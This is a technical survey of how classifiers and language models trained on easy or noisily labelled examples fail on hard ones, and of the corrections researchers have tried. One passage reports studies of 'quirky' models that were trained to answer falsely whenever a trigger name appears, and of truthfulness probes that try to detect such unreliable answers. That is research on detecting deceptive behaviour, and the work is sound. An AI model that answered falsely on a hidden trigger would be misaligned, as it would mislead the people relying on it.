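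In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) report the clearest results on how this affects individual classes. They tested Co-teaching, in which two networks train side by side and each selects the small-loss examples for the other. They used DermaMNIST, a set of skin images in which one class is much larger than the others, and made about 20% of the labels wrong. Co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labelled images of the largest class. Early in training, it discarded every correctly labelled image of two smaller classes, and its accuracy on both was zero.

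| Wrong labels in DermaMNIST | Ordinary training | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% | 80.0% | 73.1% |
| About 50% | 55.4% | 65.7% |

These are overall accuracies, averaged over the last five epochs. With half the labels wrong, Co-teaching did worse than ordinary training on most types of skin lesion, but it gained on the largest class and its overall accuracy was ten points higher. A developer who compared only the overall figures would therefore choose Co-teaching.

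Unequal class sizes alone don't always make small-loss selection fail. The same researchers made an unbalanced version of PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, and mislabelled about 20% of the images. At the end of training, Co-teaching reached 87.6% and ordinary training reached 82.5%. The result on DermaMNIST may have differed because its smaller classes are also harder, though two datasets are too few to identify the cause. In the two DermaMNIST classes that Co-teaching lost, the correctly labelled images had larger losses than most of the mislabelled images in the dataset.

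### How repeated rounds enlarge the imbalance

Both procedures usually run many times, with each new classifier choosing the training examples for the next. *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) found that, as training went on, both the number of selected examples and the accuracy of the selection rose for the common classes and fell for the rare ones. *The Rich Get Richer* (2021) describes the same kind of feedback for pseudo-labels. Accuracy improves further on groups where the first classifier is accurate, because their pseudo-labels are good, and can fall on groups where it is inaccurate, because their pseudo-labels are bad.

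The imbalance can grow, though it doesn't have to. Suppose the classifier with the boundary at −0.69 labels a large pool that is half dogs and half cats, and accepts only predictions with a probability of at least 95%. The log-odds then have to be above 2.94 or below −2.94, which means a muzzle length above 0.78 for "dog" or below −2.17 for "cat". The classifier labels 31% of the pool "dog" and 6% "cat", and leaves the rest unlabelled, so the ratio grows from 4:1 to 5.1:1.

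Suppose that the next classifier keeps the slope of 2 and takes the log of this new ratio as its intercept, and that the developer repeats the procedure. The number of "dog" labels for each "cat" label then develops as follows:

| Probability required | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.0 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

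With a threshold of 95%, a classifier trained on the labels from round 4 recognises only 35% of the cats, down from 62% at the start. With a threshold of 80%, the procedure gradually corrects the initial imbalance. In this example, the imbalance grows at thresholds above about 92% and shrinks at lower ones. A strict threshold accepts only animals at the extreme ends of the two bell curves, where a small shift of the cut-off changes the number accepted by a large proportion. A more lenient threshold accepts many ordinary cats and dogs, and because the pool is balanced, the ratio moves back towards 1:1.

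Real networks also change their features between rounds, so the 92% does not apply to them. But the direction of the effect agrees with a finding by Wang and colleagues that a higher confidence threshold could make CLIP's labels even less balanced. This is a problem for developers, who raise the threshold to get more accurate labels. In FixMatch, however, the imbalance was greatest early in training and then persisted, so it did not grow with every round.

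True labels also help. In the sky photographs, the share of mixed clouds that the classifier accepted rose from 4.3% with 100 labelled photographs to 29.4% with 2,000, then fell to 22.7% with 4,000.

### When the imbalance does not build up

If every class has the same share of easy examples, the easy and hard subsets have the same class ratio as the full dataset. Hard examples can still be difficult to separate, but the class counts don't add to the errors.

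Selecting examples separately within each class also breaks the feedback. *ProMix* (2022) takes the same number of small-loss examples from each class, as long as the class has enough of them:

number selected = min(R · n / C, size of the class),

where n is the number of training examples, C the number of classes and R the share to keep. With 50,000 images, ten classes and an R of 0.5, it selects up to 2,500 images per class, however confident the network is about each class. The survey *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) describes another method, UNICON, that was designed to remove the same imbalance. Neither kind of balancing changes which cats the classifier learns from, since the selected cats are still the easiest ones. The classes in the formula are also those given by the labels, so if many dogs are mislabelled "cat", equal numbers of labels don't mean equal numbers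 of animals.

Difficulty and over-prediction are also separate problems. *When Noise Meets Long-Tail* (2026), on labelling the regions of an image, sets a different confidence threshold for each class. It lowers the threshold for classes the network has learned poorly and raises it for classes the network predicts too often. Average recall on the rare classes was 77.1% with lowering alone, 76.3% with raising alone and 86.4% with both. A class can evidently be hard without being under-predicted, so counting predictions can miss classes that need help.

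Finally, the hard test set may be balanced by design. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the classifier with the boundary at −0.69 has an average error of 21.2% instead of 31.3%. It still mislabels 37.9% of the cats and 4.5% of the dogs, because the mix of classes in the test set doesn't affect each class's recall.

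## Language models trained on easy questions

Most of the classifiers described so far learned their classes from the training set alone. A large language model has already learned from a vast amount of text during pretraining. If that text covered college physics, ten primary-school science questions won't add much to the model's knowledge, but they may get it to use knowledge it already has. A fair test of training on easy questions must therefore compare the resulting accuracy with the same model's zero-shot accuracy (with no training on the task) and with its accuracy after training on hard questions.

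### How much of the gain easy questions recover

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, combined these accuracies, all measured on hard test questions, into a ratio:

recovered gain = (accuracy after easy training − zero-shot accuracy) / (accuracy after hard training − zero-shot accuracy).

Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard test questions right zero-shot, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones. The recovered gain is 8 / 10, or 80%. If hard training helped, a ratio of 0% means that easy training didn't change accuracy, and a negative ratio means that it lowered accuracy. The ratio doesn't measure how well the model does on hard questions. In this example, the model still gets 42% of them wrong after easy training.

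The researchers mainly tested Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model, and adapted it to the task in three ways: putting eight to ten solved examples in the prompt, training a linear classifier on the model's internal representations, and fine-tuning a small set of added weights. The last two methods used 160 examples each. The researchers measured difficulty in seven ways. Six describe the question from a person's point of view: school grade, expert rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how low a probability a group of smaller language models assigns to the correct answer.

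With examples in the prompt, the main results were:

| Questions | Easy | Hard | Hard test questions | Recovered gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | grades 3–5 | grade 8 | 1,588 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | high school | college | 603 | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia) | 1–2 steps | 4–5 steps | 427 | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 333 | 79% ± 60 |

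Two other difficulty measures for ARC gave ratios of 98% and 100%, which is why the headline range is 70–100%. Fine-tuning gave ratios in the same range for every dataset except GSM8K, where training on easy questions seemed to work less well.

Only the ARC figures are precise. The paper calls the results statistically significant, but its p-value is 0.079 for both MMLU and StrategyQA. The ratio is unstable because it divides one small difference by another. On the full MMLU set, ten examples in the prompt raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 56.8%, and one percentage point on 603 questions is about six answers.

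The easy examples might only have shown the model what an answer should look like. To check this, the researchers wrote trivially simple examples in the same format. Accuracy on the hard questions still depended on the difficulty of the examples in the prompt, so format can't be the whole explanation. The researchers could not check whether Llama-2's pretraining text contained the test questions. If it did, the model may partly have been recalling answers.

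The benefit seems to shrink as the gap in difficulty grows. On college questions, Hase and colleagues found a recovered gain of 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. Both sets of school questions came from ARC, so a change of dataset doesn't explain the fall from 74% to 57%, though it may explain part of the fall from 97% to 74%.

Easy questions can even be the better choice for training if hard ones cost more to label or are mislabeled more often. When the researchers assumed that a hard question costs twice as much to label, spending the budget on easy questions gave higher accuracy on hard ones more often than not. On MMLU, they made hard labels wrong twice as often as easy ones, and training on easy questions was better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

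### Chess puzzles and ten levels of difficulty

At about the same time, a test on chess gave a much less favourable result. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family to predict the first move of a puzzle's solution. Each puzzle has an Elo rating based on how often human players of known strength solve it. The easy training sets contained only puzzles rated below cut-offs ranging from 800 to 1300, and the hard test set contained puzzles rated 2000 or more.

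Averaged over all test puzzles, the models fine-tuned on easy puzzles did better than the zero-shot model. The improvement often extended beyond the training range, to ratings of 1500 or higher. But on the hard puzzles, the fine-tuned models did about the same as the zero-shot model or slightly worse. The recovered gain would therefore be about zero or negative, if training on hard puzzles helps at all.

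The same researchers also tested ordinary language tasks and defined an example's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that consistently got it right. For a fixed number of training examples, including harder ones generally raised accuracy, although large models trained only on easy examples often did well. Small models got worse once the training examples were too difficult for them to fit.

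In 2025, Kordi and colleagues ran the most fine-grained test. They split each of their six benchmarks into ten equal groups by Rasch difficulty, then fine-tuned seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on one group at a time and tested each fine-tuned model on the other nine. Accuracy improved mostly on groups close in difficulty to the training group. On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest group helped on neighbouring groups, but the benefit shrank quickly from the middle of the difficulty range upwards. When the training and test groups were far apart in difficulty, accuracy sometimes fell below the zero-shot level. On ARC, training on any group barely changed accuracy.

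Some of these groups are very small. The benchmark MuSR has 756 questions, or about 76 per group, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points. A single cell in the results for MuSR, ARC or GSM8K is therefore weak evidence. The pattern is more convincing because it recurs across models and benchmarks.

### Why the results disagree

Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to how difficulty is measured, since human measures correlate only weakly with difficulty for models. If two bell-shaped measures have a correlation of 0.3, about 36% of the questions in the easiest 30% by one measure are in the harder half by the other. An "easy" training set chosen by school grade may therefore contain many questions that are hard for the model. The choice of measure can't explain the whole disagreement, because Hase and colleagues also found high ratios with their model-based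 measure.

The size of the gap between training and test difficulty also matters. Dividing examples into ten difficulty groups allows tests across the whole range, while comparing high-school with college questions covers only a modest step. The third-grade and chess results both suggest that models generalize worse across large gaps, so the studies agree on this more than their titles imply.

I think the baseline explains at least as much.

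Hase and colleagues divide the gain from easy training by the gain from hard training, while Kordi and colleagues report the gain over the zero-shot model. If a model scores 50% zero-shot, 51% after easy training and 51.2% after hard training, the recovered gain is 83%, but easy training added only one point. Hase and colleagues also used a base model, Llama-2-70B, which a few examples could help a lot, whereas Kordi and colleagues started from models already trained to follow instructions.

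The result probably also depends on the task. Answering a science question often requires a fact from the model's pretraining data, and easy examples can prompt the model to supply it. Solving a difficult chess puzzle requires working out a sequence of moves, and easy puzzles may not prompt or teach the model to do that.

### Judging answers instead of writing them

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) distinguished generators, which write solutions, from evaluators, which score them. They used MATH, a set of competition problems in five difficulty levels, and treated levels 1–3 as easy and levels 4–5 as hard. On a test set with all levels, generators fine-tuned on only the easy levels scored between 0.8 and 3.2 percentage points lower than generators fine-tuned on all five.

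The evaluators learned from easy problems to judge whether each step of a solution was correct. The researchers then had a generator write many solutions to each test problem and chose an answer by vote, weighting each solution by the evaluator's score. The weighted vote beat an unweighted one, and its advantage was larger on the hard problems. The researchers concluded that evaluators transfer from easy problems to hard ones better than generators do.

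The evidence is weaker when the evaluator supplies the reward for further training. In the best run with a 7-billion-parameter model, overall accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the previous record of 33.0%, set by a model trained on all levels. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on the easy problems but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on the hard ones, a gain of three problems out of 262.

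An evaluator classifies solutions as correct or incorrect, so one could in principle compute a confusion matrix for each difficulty level. Sun and colleagues instead judged their evaluators by the final accuracy of the vote, which depends mostly on how the evaluator ranks solutions to the same problem. An evaluator that scored every solution to a hard problem too low could still rank them correctly, so good voting results don't rule out a badly misplaced threshold between correct and incorrect.

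### Reinforcement learning and the limits of easy problems

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own answers. The common method GRPO has the model answer each question several times and rewards each answer relative to the group's average. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. With eight answers and a probability p of getting each one right, the chance of a mixed group is

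1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is 99% when p is 0.5, but only 8% when p is 0.99, and zero when the model can never solve the problem.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, trained models by GRPO on either the easiest or the hardest tenth of GSM8K, ranked by how often the untrained model solved each problem. The gains are in percentage points on the ordinary test set:

| Model | Gain from easiest tenth | Gain from hardest tenth | Training steps with mixed answers (easiest / hardest) |
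|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 34.2 | 4% / 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 39.4 | 8% / 30% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 37.3 | 7% / 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 40.3 | 21% / 55% |

Llama started from a much lower accuracy, so it could still learn from even its easiest problems. The other models did poorly when trained on easy problems more because of the method than because easy examples fail in general. Pikus and colleagues also report that only the model trained on hard problems improved on AIME, a far more difficult competition. Its score rose from 33.3% to 40.0%, but that is a gain of only one question on a 15-question test.

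Problems can also be too hard to be useful for training. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29.0% of MATH's level 4 problems after GRPO training on levels 1–3, compared with 24.9% after training on all five levels. Training on a random sample from all levels, the same size as the easy set, gave even worse results than training on the full set, so shorter training doesn't explain the improvement. This is compatible with the results on GSM8K, because the model still got some of the hardest grade-school problems right and others wrong, while a small model may almost never solve a level 5 problem.

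Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained separate Qwen2.5 models on each level of MATH. Models trained on hard levels also did well on easy ones, but models trained on easy levels did poorly on hard ones. The models' average scores over all the levels were nearly identical, so the average again hid the difference. The tests in this comparison included the problems each model had trained on, so part of the gap at each level may come from the model having already seen those problems.

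Other recent results also depend on the task and the training method. In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026), replacing all the easy training examples of a translation model with hard ones raised its accuracy on specialist terms from 78.7% to 89.9%. Replacing only a quarter of them gave 71% of that improvement. Lu and colleagues found the opposite when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on photographs. Including the hard examples, which made up 13.5% of the data, lowered accuracy on unusual test images, and those examples produced much larger changes to the weights. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied a method in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own answers. Training on only very easy or only very hard mathematics generally gave worse results than training on a varied mixture.

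### Missing labels and wrong labels

A model trained only on easy examples, all correctly labeled, has to extend what it learned to new, harder inputs. This differs from training on hard examples when some of their labels are wrong, because then the model is trained to give wrong answers to those examples.

Suppose a labeller labels 85% of a set of cat and dog photographs correctly. If the mistakes are random, most labels for each kind of photograph are still correct, so a model that learns the most common label for each kind can be right nearly every time. But if the mistakes are systematic, and the labeller calls every curled-up cat a dog but gets everything else right, the model learns the same error and is right only 85% of the time.

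The main experiments of Burns and colleagues were of this second kind. They had a weak model label the data, fine-tuned a stronger model on those labels, and measured

performance gap recovered = (student − labeller) / (student trained on true labels − labeller).

Here the baseline is the labeller's accuracy instead of the zero-shot accuracy. In one test on ImageNet, 56.6% of the labels from AlexNet, a 2012 network, were correct. A stronger vision model reached 64.2% accuracy when trained on those labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels, so it recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or about 42%.

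The language models in these experiments learned some of their labellers' mistakes. They agreed with the labeller more often than the labeller was right, and when the labeller was much weaker than they were, their accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. Larger models copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones despite having more capacity to do so, probably because a weak model's errors are hard for a much stronger model to predict.

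Further tests support this explanation. In one, the labeller was a linear classifier that used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. The student was barely more accurate than these labels, but it became substantially more accurate than its labels when they contained the same number of random mistakes. In another, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence stating the labeller's verdict to every question. The share of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

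Human labels can also be less accurate than a model could be. One task in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) was to guess whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post. Human labels for the training examples were only 53.8% correct. A prompt containing them did not bring out the model's full ability, and a method without human labels did better. But the same method did no better than chance at predicting one researcher's private taste in poems, which the model had no way of knowing.

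### Answer letters and fixed classes

Most of these studies report how much accuracy a model loses but not which classes it merges, because the answer letters in a multiple-choice test stand for something different in each question.

Yes-or-no questions have fixed labels, and a difficulty measure can separate the two classes. Hase and colleagues could not use answer length to measure difficulty on StrategyQA, because "no" is shorter than "yes" and an easy subset chosen by length would have contained only questions whose answer is "no".

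A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested such probes on models trained to answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. Probes trained only on easy Alice examples did slightly worse on hard Alice examples than probes trained without that restriction. The probes trained on easy Alice examples still detected much of the truth on hard Bob examples, where the models' answers were unreliable.

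In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods under less favourable conditions. They built datasets with more realistic problems, and no method they tried handled all of them reliably. The full paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that conspicuous features unrelated to truth misled every prompting and probing method. Unequal numbers of true and false examples harmed some methods, and many were overconfident on questions of value, which may have no correct answer. The first two problems are the spurious cues and class imbalance described in earlier sections, here affecting pretrained language models.

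A change of subject can hurt a probe more than a change of difficulty. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B were nearly perfect on the type of statement they were trained on. But on other types, one probe trained on a special form of lying ranked a random true statement above a random false one only about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Under the bell-curve assumption, this is a d′ of about −0.8, which means the probe's scores were still related to truth, but in the wrong direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks mostly relied on different directions in the model's activity. Both results count against one explanation Hase and colleagues offered for their findings, which is that easy examples make a model rely on a general representation of truth.

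Harmful-content filters also have fixed classes, and their hard cases are easy to describe: abuse without abusive words, and harmless comments with strong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives this confusion matrix for a classifier tested on 4,000 online comments:

| True class | Predicted non-toxic | Predicted toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 3,566 | 118 |
| Toxic | 120 | 196 |

The classifier missed 38% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. The paper nevertheless concludes that it favours neither class, because the two kinds of error are almost equal in number. The missed comments tended to be indirect or rhetorical, while the false alarms were often political or emotional comments with strong wording. One would expect this pattern from a classifier that relies on individual words.

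Commercial filters have a similar weakness. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that they had difficulty with implicit hate speech, especially when a text didn't name the group it attacked. Positive words also caused some errors. Neither study trained a filter only on blatant cases, so neither shows whether easy training data causes these errors or whether indirect abuse is hard to detect regardless of training.

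## Corrections and the assumptions they need

A developer who finds a collapsed pair can change which examples the classifier trains on, how much weight each one gets, or how the program uses the classifier's scores. Each correction assumes that the training set contains at least a few hard examples, or that something stays the same between the easy examples and the hard ones. If the assumption is false, the correction may do nothing or make the errors worse.

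### Resampling

Resampling changes how many examples of each class the classifier trains on. Pukowski and Osmani tried it in 2025 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where all classes have the same number of images but some are harder than others. They removed easy images from the easy classes and added images to the hard classes. The added images were copies of existing ones or blends of similar ones made with SMOTE. None of the four ways of adding images meaningfully changed the gaps in recall between classes.

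Their main explanation is that copies and blends contain almost nothing new. This fits the theory of the decision boundary. Once a network separates its training set, the examples nearest the boundary matter most, and a copy of one of them lies in the same place as the original. They also suspect that their measure of hardness, the area under the margin, may misidentify which classes need more images.

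Removing images had a much larger effect. Ranking all of CIFAR-10 together and removing the easiest 70% gave recalls from 0.84 to 0.96 across the classes, a gap of about 0.1. Removing the easiest 70% of each class separately, which kept the classes equal in size, gave recalls from 0.62 to 0.97, a gap of 0.35. A single ranking removes more images from the easy classes. At a removal rate of 50%, for example, it removed about 65% of the easiest class and 20% of the hardest.

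Both datasets in this comparison are reduced. Networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 recognised 89% of the cats, the weakest class, so removing images did not improve on the full dataset. At higher removal rates, the ranking of the two reduced datasets reversed because the easy classes ran short of images.

A later version of the work, *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, added new images instead of copies. Adding real images that the researchers had held back narrowed the recall gap between the average easy class and the average hard class by about 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on CIFAR-100. In experiments without held-back images, they added the hardest images generated by a diffusion model. At best, this cut the CIFAR-10 gap by about a third, to 0.029, and the CIFAR-100 gap by about a sixth, to 0.138. Picking the generated images at random narrowed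 the gap about half as much.

Average accuracy held steady or rose slightly, but the gaps in precision grew. The classifier predicted the hard classes more often, both correctly and incorrectly, as it would after a change of threshold. Some of the improvement in recall may therefore not come from a better ability to tell the classes apart.

### Quotas for each class

Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, reduce a dataset by giving each class a quota in proportion to its error rate:

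share of class k to keep ∝ 1 − recall of class k.

The developer then randomly chooses which images to keep within each class. Suppose a training set has 1,000 each of cats, dogs, cars and trucks, with recalls of 30%, 86%, 80% and 80%, and the developer wants to keep 2,000 images. The formula gives a number of cats above 1,000, so the developer keeps all the cats. The other 1,000 images are dogs, cars and trucks in the ratio 14:20:20, or about 259, 370 and 370.

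Their theory shows what such quotas do. For example, an easy class might have an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a hard class an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. With equal numbers of examples, the best boundary mislabels 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one. Keeping half as many easy-class examples as hard-class ones moves the boundary so that both error rates are 9.1%. The average error rises slightly, from 8.5% to 9.1%, because the two classes overlap as much as before.

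On CIFAR-100, halving the dataset in this way raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4% but lowered average accuracy by just under 6 points. Training on all the images and giving the hard classes more weight in the loss raised worst-class accuracy by 5.7 points. Filling each class's quota at random also worked better than filling it with hard images, which changes the inputs within the class as well as their number.

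The recalls must be measured on examples like those the classifier will face. In the earlier four-class example, recall on easy photographs was 94% for every class, so quotas based on those photographs would be equal and the cats would get no extra places.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UNSEEN*, favour hard classes without setting quotas. They split the training set into four parts, train a network on each, and score every image only with networks that have not trained on it. Ordinary scores come from a network that has trained on the same images, and they are less informative because a network that has fitted its training images is almost certain about nearly all of them. On CIFAR-100, the image rankings from two runs of the ordinary method had a correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.92 for the new method.

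Keeping the images with the highest scores and then applying a second round of selection removed 30% of ImageNet with almost no loss in accuracy, which was 73.55%, compared with 73.61% on the full dataset and 72.16% after random removal. With 70% of CIFAR-100 removed, accuracy was 68.5% with this method, 66.3% with random selection and 35.0% with selection by EL2N. Most images of the hardest class moved up the ranking, and accuracy varied less between classes than with ordinary scores.

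With all these methods, the developer selects from hard examples already in hand. If the training set contains only easy examples of cats, raising the quota for cats just adds more easy examples.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting keeps the training set but changes how much each example counts. The weight of an example is the ratio of its probability in the test data to its probability in the training data:

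w(x, y) = Q(x, y) / P(x, y).

Multiplying each training loss by this weight and averaging gives the expected test loss, because P cancels out:

Σ P(x, y) · [Q(x, y) / P(x, y)] · loss = Σ Q(x, y) · loss.

Suppose half of the test photographs are hard but only 10% of the training photographs are. If the two sets otherwise match, each hard training photograph gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and each easy one a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56. The weighted average is then correct but noisier. A thousand weighted photographs give an average about as precise as roughly 360 equally weighted ones would. If only 1% of the training photographs are hard, each hard one gets a weight of 50, and the thousand are only as precise as about 40.

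If the training set contains no hard photographs, no example receives the large weight, and the weighted training loss leaves out the loss on the hard half of the test set. Every easy photograph gets the same weight, 0.5, so the classifier learns exactly what it would have learned without weights.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the weighted loss is always lower than the true test loss when the training data cover only part of the region the test data cover. In their example, the test data cover four squares in a two-by-two grid, but the training data cover only the two on the left, with red points at the top and blue points at the bottom. A horizontal boundary classifies every test point correctly if the squares on the right have the same colours, but gets half the points wrong if their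 colours are swapped. The weights are the same in both cases, so they can't correct the error.

The researchers' own method identifies which of a few labelled test examples lie outside the range of the training set, and trains on those directly. It uses the rest to estimate weights for the training examples. In one test, networks learned to separate odd digits from even ones using only the digits 0 to 3, and were then tested on all ten. In another, they were trained on red digits and tested on red, green and blue ones. The third test used photographs in 20 groups of five classes, with two classes from each group available for training.

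| Method | Odd and even digits | Coloured digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 80.5% | 39.5% | 55.8% |
| Training only on the few labelled test examples | 78.9% | 31.2% | 28.6% |
| Ordinary training, then the few examples | 88.3% | 80.4% | 42.8% |
| Combined method | 95.2% | 93.9% | 59.7% |

The digit tests used only two labelled examples per digit. On the coloured digits, simply training on these examples afterwards gave twice the accuracy of importance weighting, so the labels account for most of the gain. On the photographs, where the missing classes look quite different from those in the training set, the combined method gained only 4 points. The missing inputs in these tests were new kinds of image, and no measure of difficulty had ranked them as hard.

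Weighting is better suited to the reverse case, where the training data contain inputs that never occur in the test data, because those inputs can get a weight near zero. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) is a recent example.

### Correcting for new class shares

Prior correction leaves the classifier alone and adjusts its outputs to the class shares in the test data. If those shares are unknown, the developer can estimate them without test labels. Suppose a classifier labels a share h of class A "A" and a share f of class B "A". If A's true share of the test set is π, the share of "A" predictions is

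q = π · h + (1 − π) · f,

and solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (h − f).

The developer measures h and f on labelled examples and counts q on the unlabelled test set. With more than two classes, the same calculation inverts the confusion matrix. The calculation relies on h and f being the same in both sets, which holds under prior shift, where the inputs within each class don't change.

The second step multiplies each class's probability by its new share divided by its training share, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the training set was half A and A's new share is 20%, an input with a 60% probability of being A ends up with 27%.

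When the assumption holds, the gains can be large. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021) trained a network on equal numbers of photographs from 365 types of scene and tested it on very unequal numbers. Correcting with estimated class shares raised accuracy from 58.2% to 82.0%, and using the true shares would have raised it to 88.1%. The researchers created the shift by removing test images from some classes, so the inputs within each class stayed the same by design.

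Even then, the formula can give impossible shares. If h is 0.8 and f is 0.2, but the classifier happens to predict "A" for every item in a small test set, the formula puts A's share at 133% and B's at −33%. On a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal classes in training and equal ones in testing, plain matrix inversion lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 21.4%, while a version that rules out negative shares raised it to 33.0%. Sipka and colleagues advise against estimating the shares at all from an extremely small test set.

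On all three datasets, prior correction gave better results than retraining on resampled classes when the new class shares were known. It corrects the model's outputs, so it needed no new training. On the unequal version of CIFAR-100, for example, it reached 34.1%, compared with 22.4% for retraining.

### A wrong estimate from an easy confusion matrix

Moving from easy to hard examples usually changes h and f as well as the class shares. Suppose the classifier has these rates:

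| | Share of A labelled "A" (h) | Share of B labelled "A" (f) | Difference (h − f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy examples | 98% | 5% | 0.93 |
| Hard examples | 90% | 60% | 0.30 |

If 20% of the hard examples are A, the share of "A" predictions is 0.2 · 0.90 + 0.8 · 0.60, or 66%. A developer who uses the easy matrix calculates

π = (0.66 − 0.05) / 0.93 = 0.656,

so the estimate is about 66% instead of 20%. The formula treats nearly all the "A" predictions as correct, because nearly all of them would be correct on easy examples.

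The training set was half A, so in the second step the wrong estimate nearly doubles the odds of "A", while the right one would divide them by four. This raises the input's probability of being A from 60% to 74%, when it should fall to 27%. The classifier was already labelling too many Bs "A", and the correction makes it mislabel even more of them.

*Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) points out that the confusion-matrix method is valid only under prior shift, so poor results are to be expected under other kinds of shift. Using probabilities instead of labels does not by itself avoid the problem. In simulations in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025), several methods got worse as the researchers added larger constants to the classifier's log-odds.

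With the hard matrix, the formula gives (0.66 − 0.60) / 0.30, which is the correct 20%. The matrix therefore has to come from labelled hard examples. But the estimate is imprecise, because the formula divides by h − f (Youden's index for the pair), which magnifies small errors in q and f when the classifier barely separates the two classes. With 100 labelled hard examples per class and 1,000 unlabelled ones, the 95% margin of error is about 28 percentage points. If the classifier could not separate the classes at all, h − f would be zero and the formula would be undefined. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) states the general requirement that the classes' input distributions be linearly independent, however many classes there are.

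A developer who has labelled hard examples may not need the formula. Counting the As in a random sample of 200 hard examples estimates their share to within about 5.5 points. The matrix is more useful when the class shares keep changing, for instance from month to month, while the hard inputs within each class stay the same.

### Adapting to the test inputs

Test-time adaptation adjusts a network to new, unlabelled inputs. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale internal values using averages recorded during training. A simple form of adaptation replaces these averages with those of the current batch of test images.

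In the muzzle-length example, dogs average +1, cats average −1, and the boundary is at 0. A new camera makes every muzzle look longer by 1, so the classifier mislabels half of the cats. If the batch has equal numbers of cats and dogs, its average is 1, and subtracting that average returns each class's error to the original 15.9%.

Now suppose the camera is unchanged but the batch has four cats for every dog. Its average is −0.6 because the class shares changed, but the adaptation subtracts that average as if the inputs had changed. This moves the average cat to −0.4, and the classifier mislabels 34.5% of the cats instead of 15.9%.

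Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, found the same problem in a network for CIFAR-10. Adaptation is known to help with noise, blur and similar damage to images. But when the largest class had 100 times as many damaged test images as the smallest, the adapted network did worse than the original. It lost accuracy mainly on the common classes and tended to confuse planes with ships, cars with trucks, and cats with dogs, whatever the type of damage.

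Because these confusions were regular, the researchers could train a small additional network to reverse them. Before testing, they gave the classifier batches of labelled training images with deliberately unequal class shares, and the additional network learned how to adjust the classifier's scores. This raised the adapted classifier's accuracy by 5.7 points when the largest class was 10 times the size of the smallest, and by 18.1 points when it was 100 times as large. Some of this gain came from repairing damage caused by the adaptation. The method assumes that unequal shares cause the same confusions in clean training images as in damaged test images.

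Adaptation can therefore reduce errors caused by a uniform change in the inputs, such as a new camera or added noise. It cannot help the network recognize a curled-up cat if the network never learned the features that distinguish curled-up cats from curled-up dogs.

### Ensembles, abstention and merged classes

An ensemble reduces scattered errors. Şimşek and colleagues found that combining several ResNets helped most on images where the networks disagreed. Different designs can also make different mistakes, which is why Anderson and colleagues gained more from combining two methods of recognising birds than from combining copies of one.

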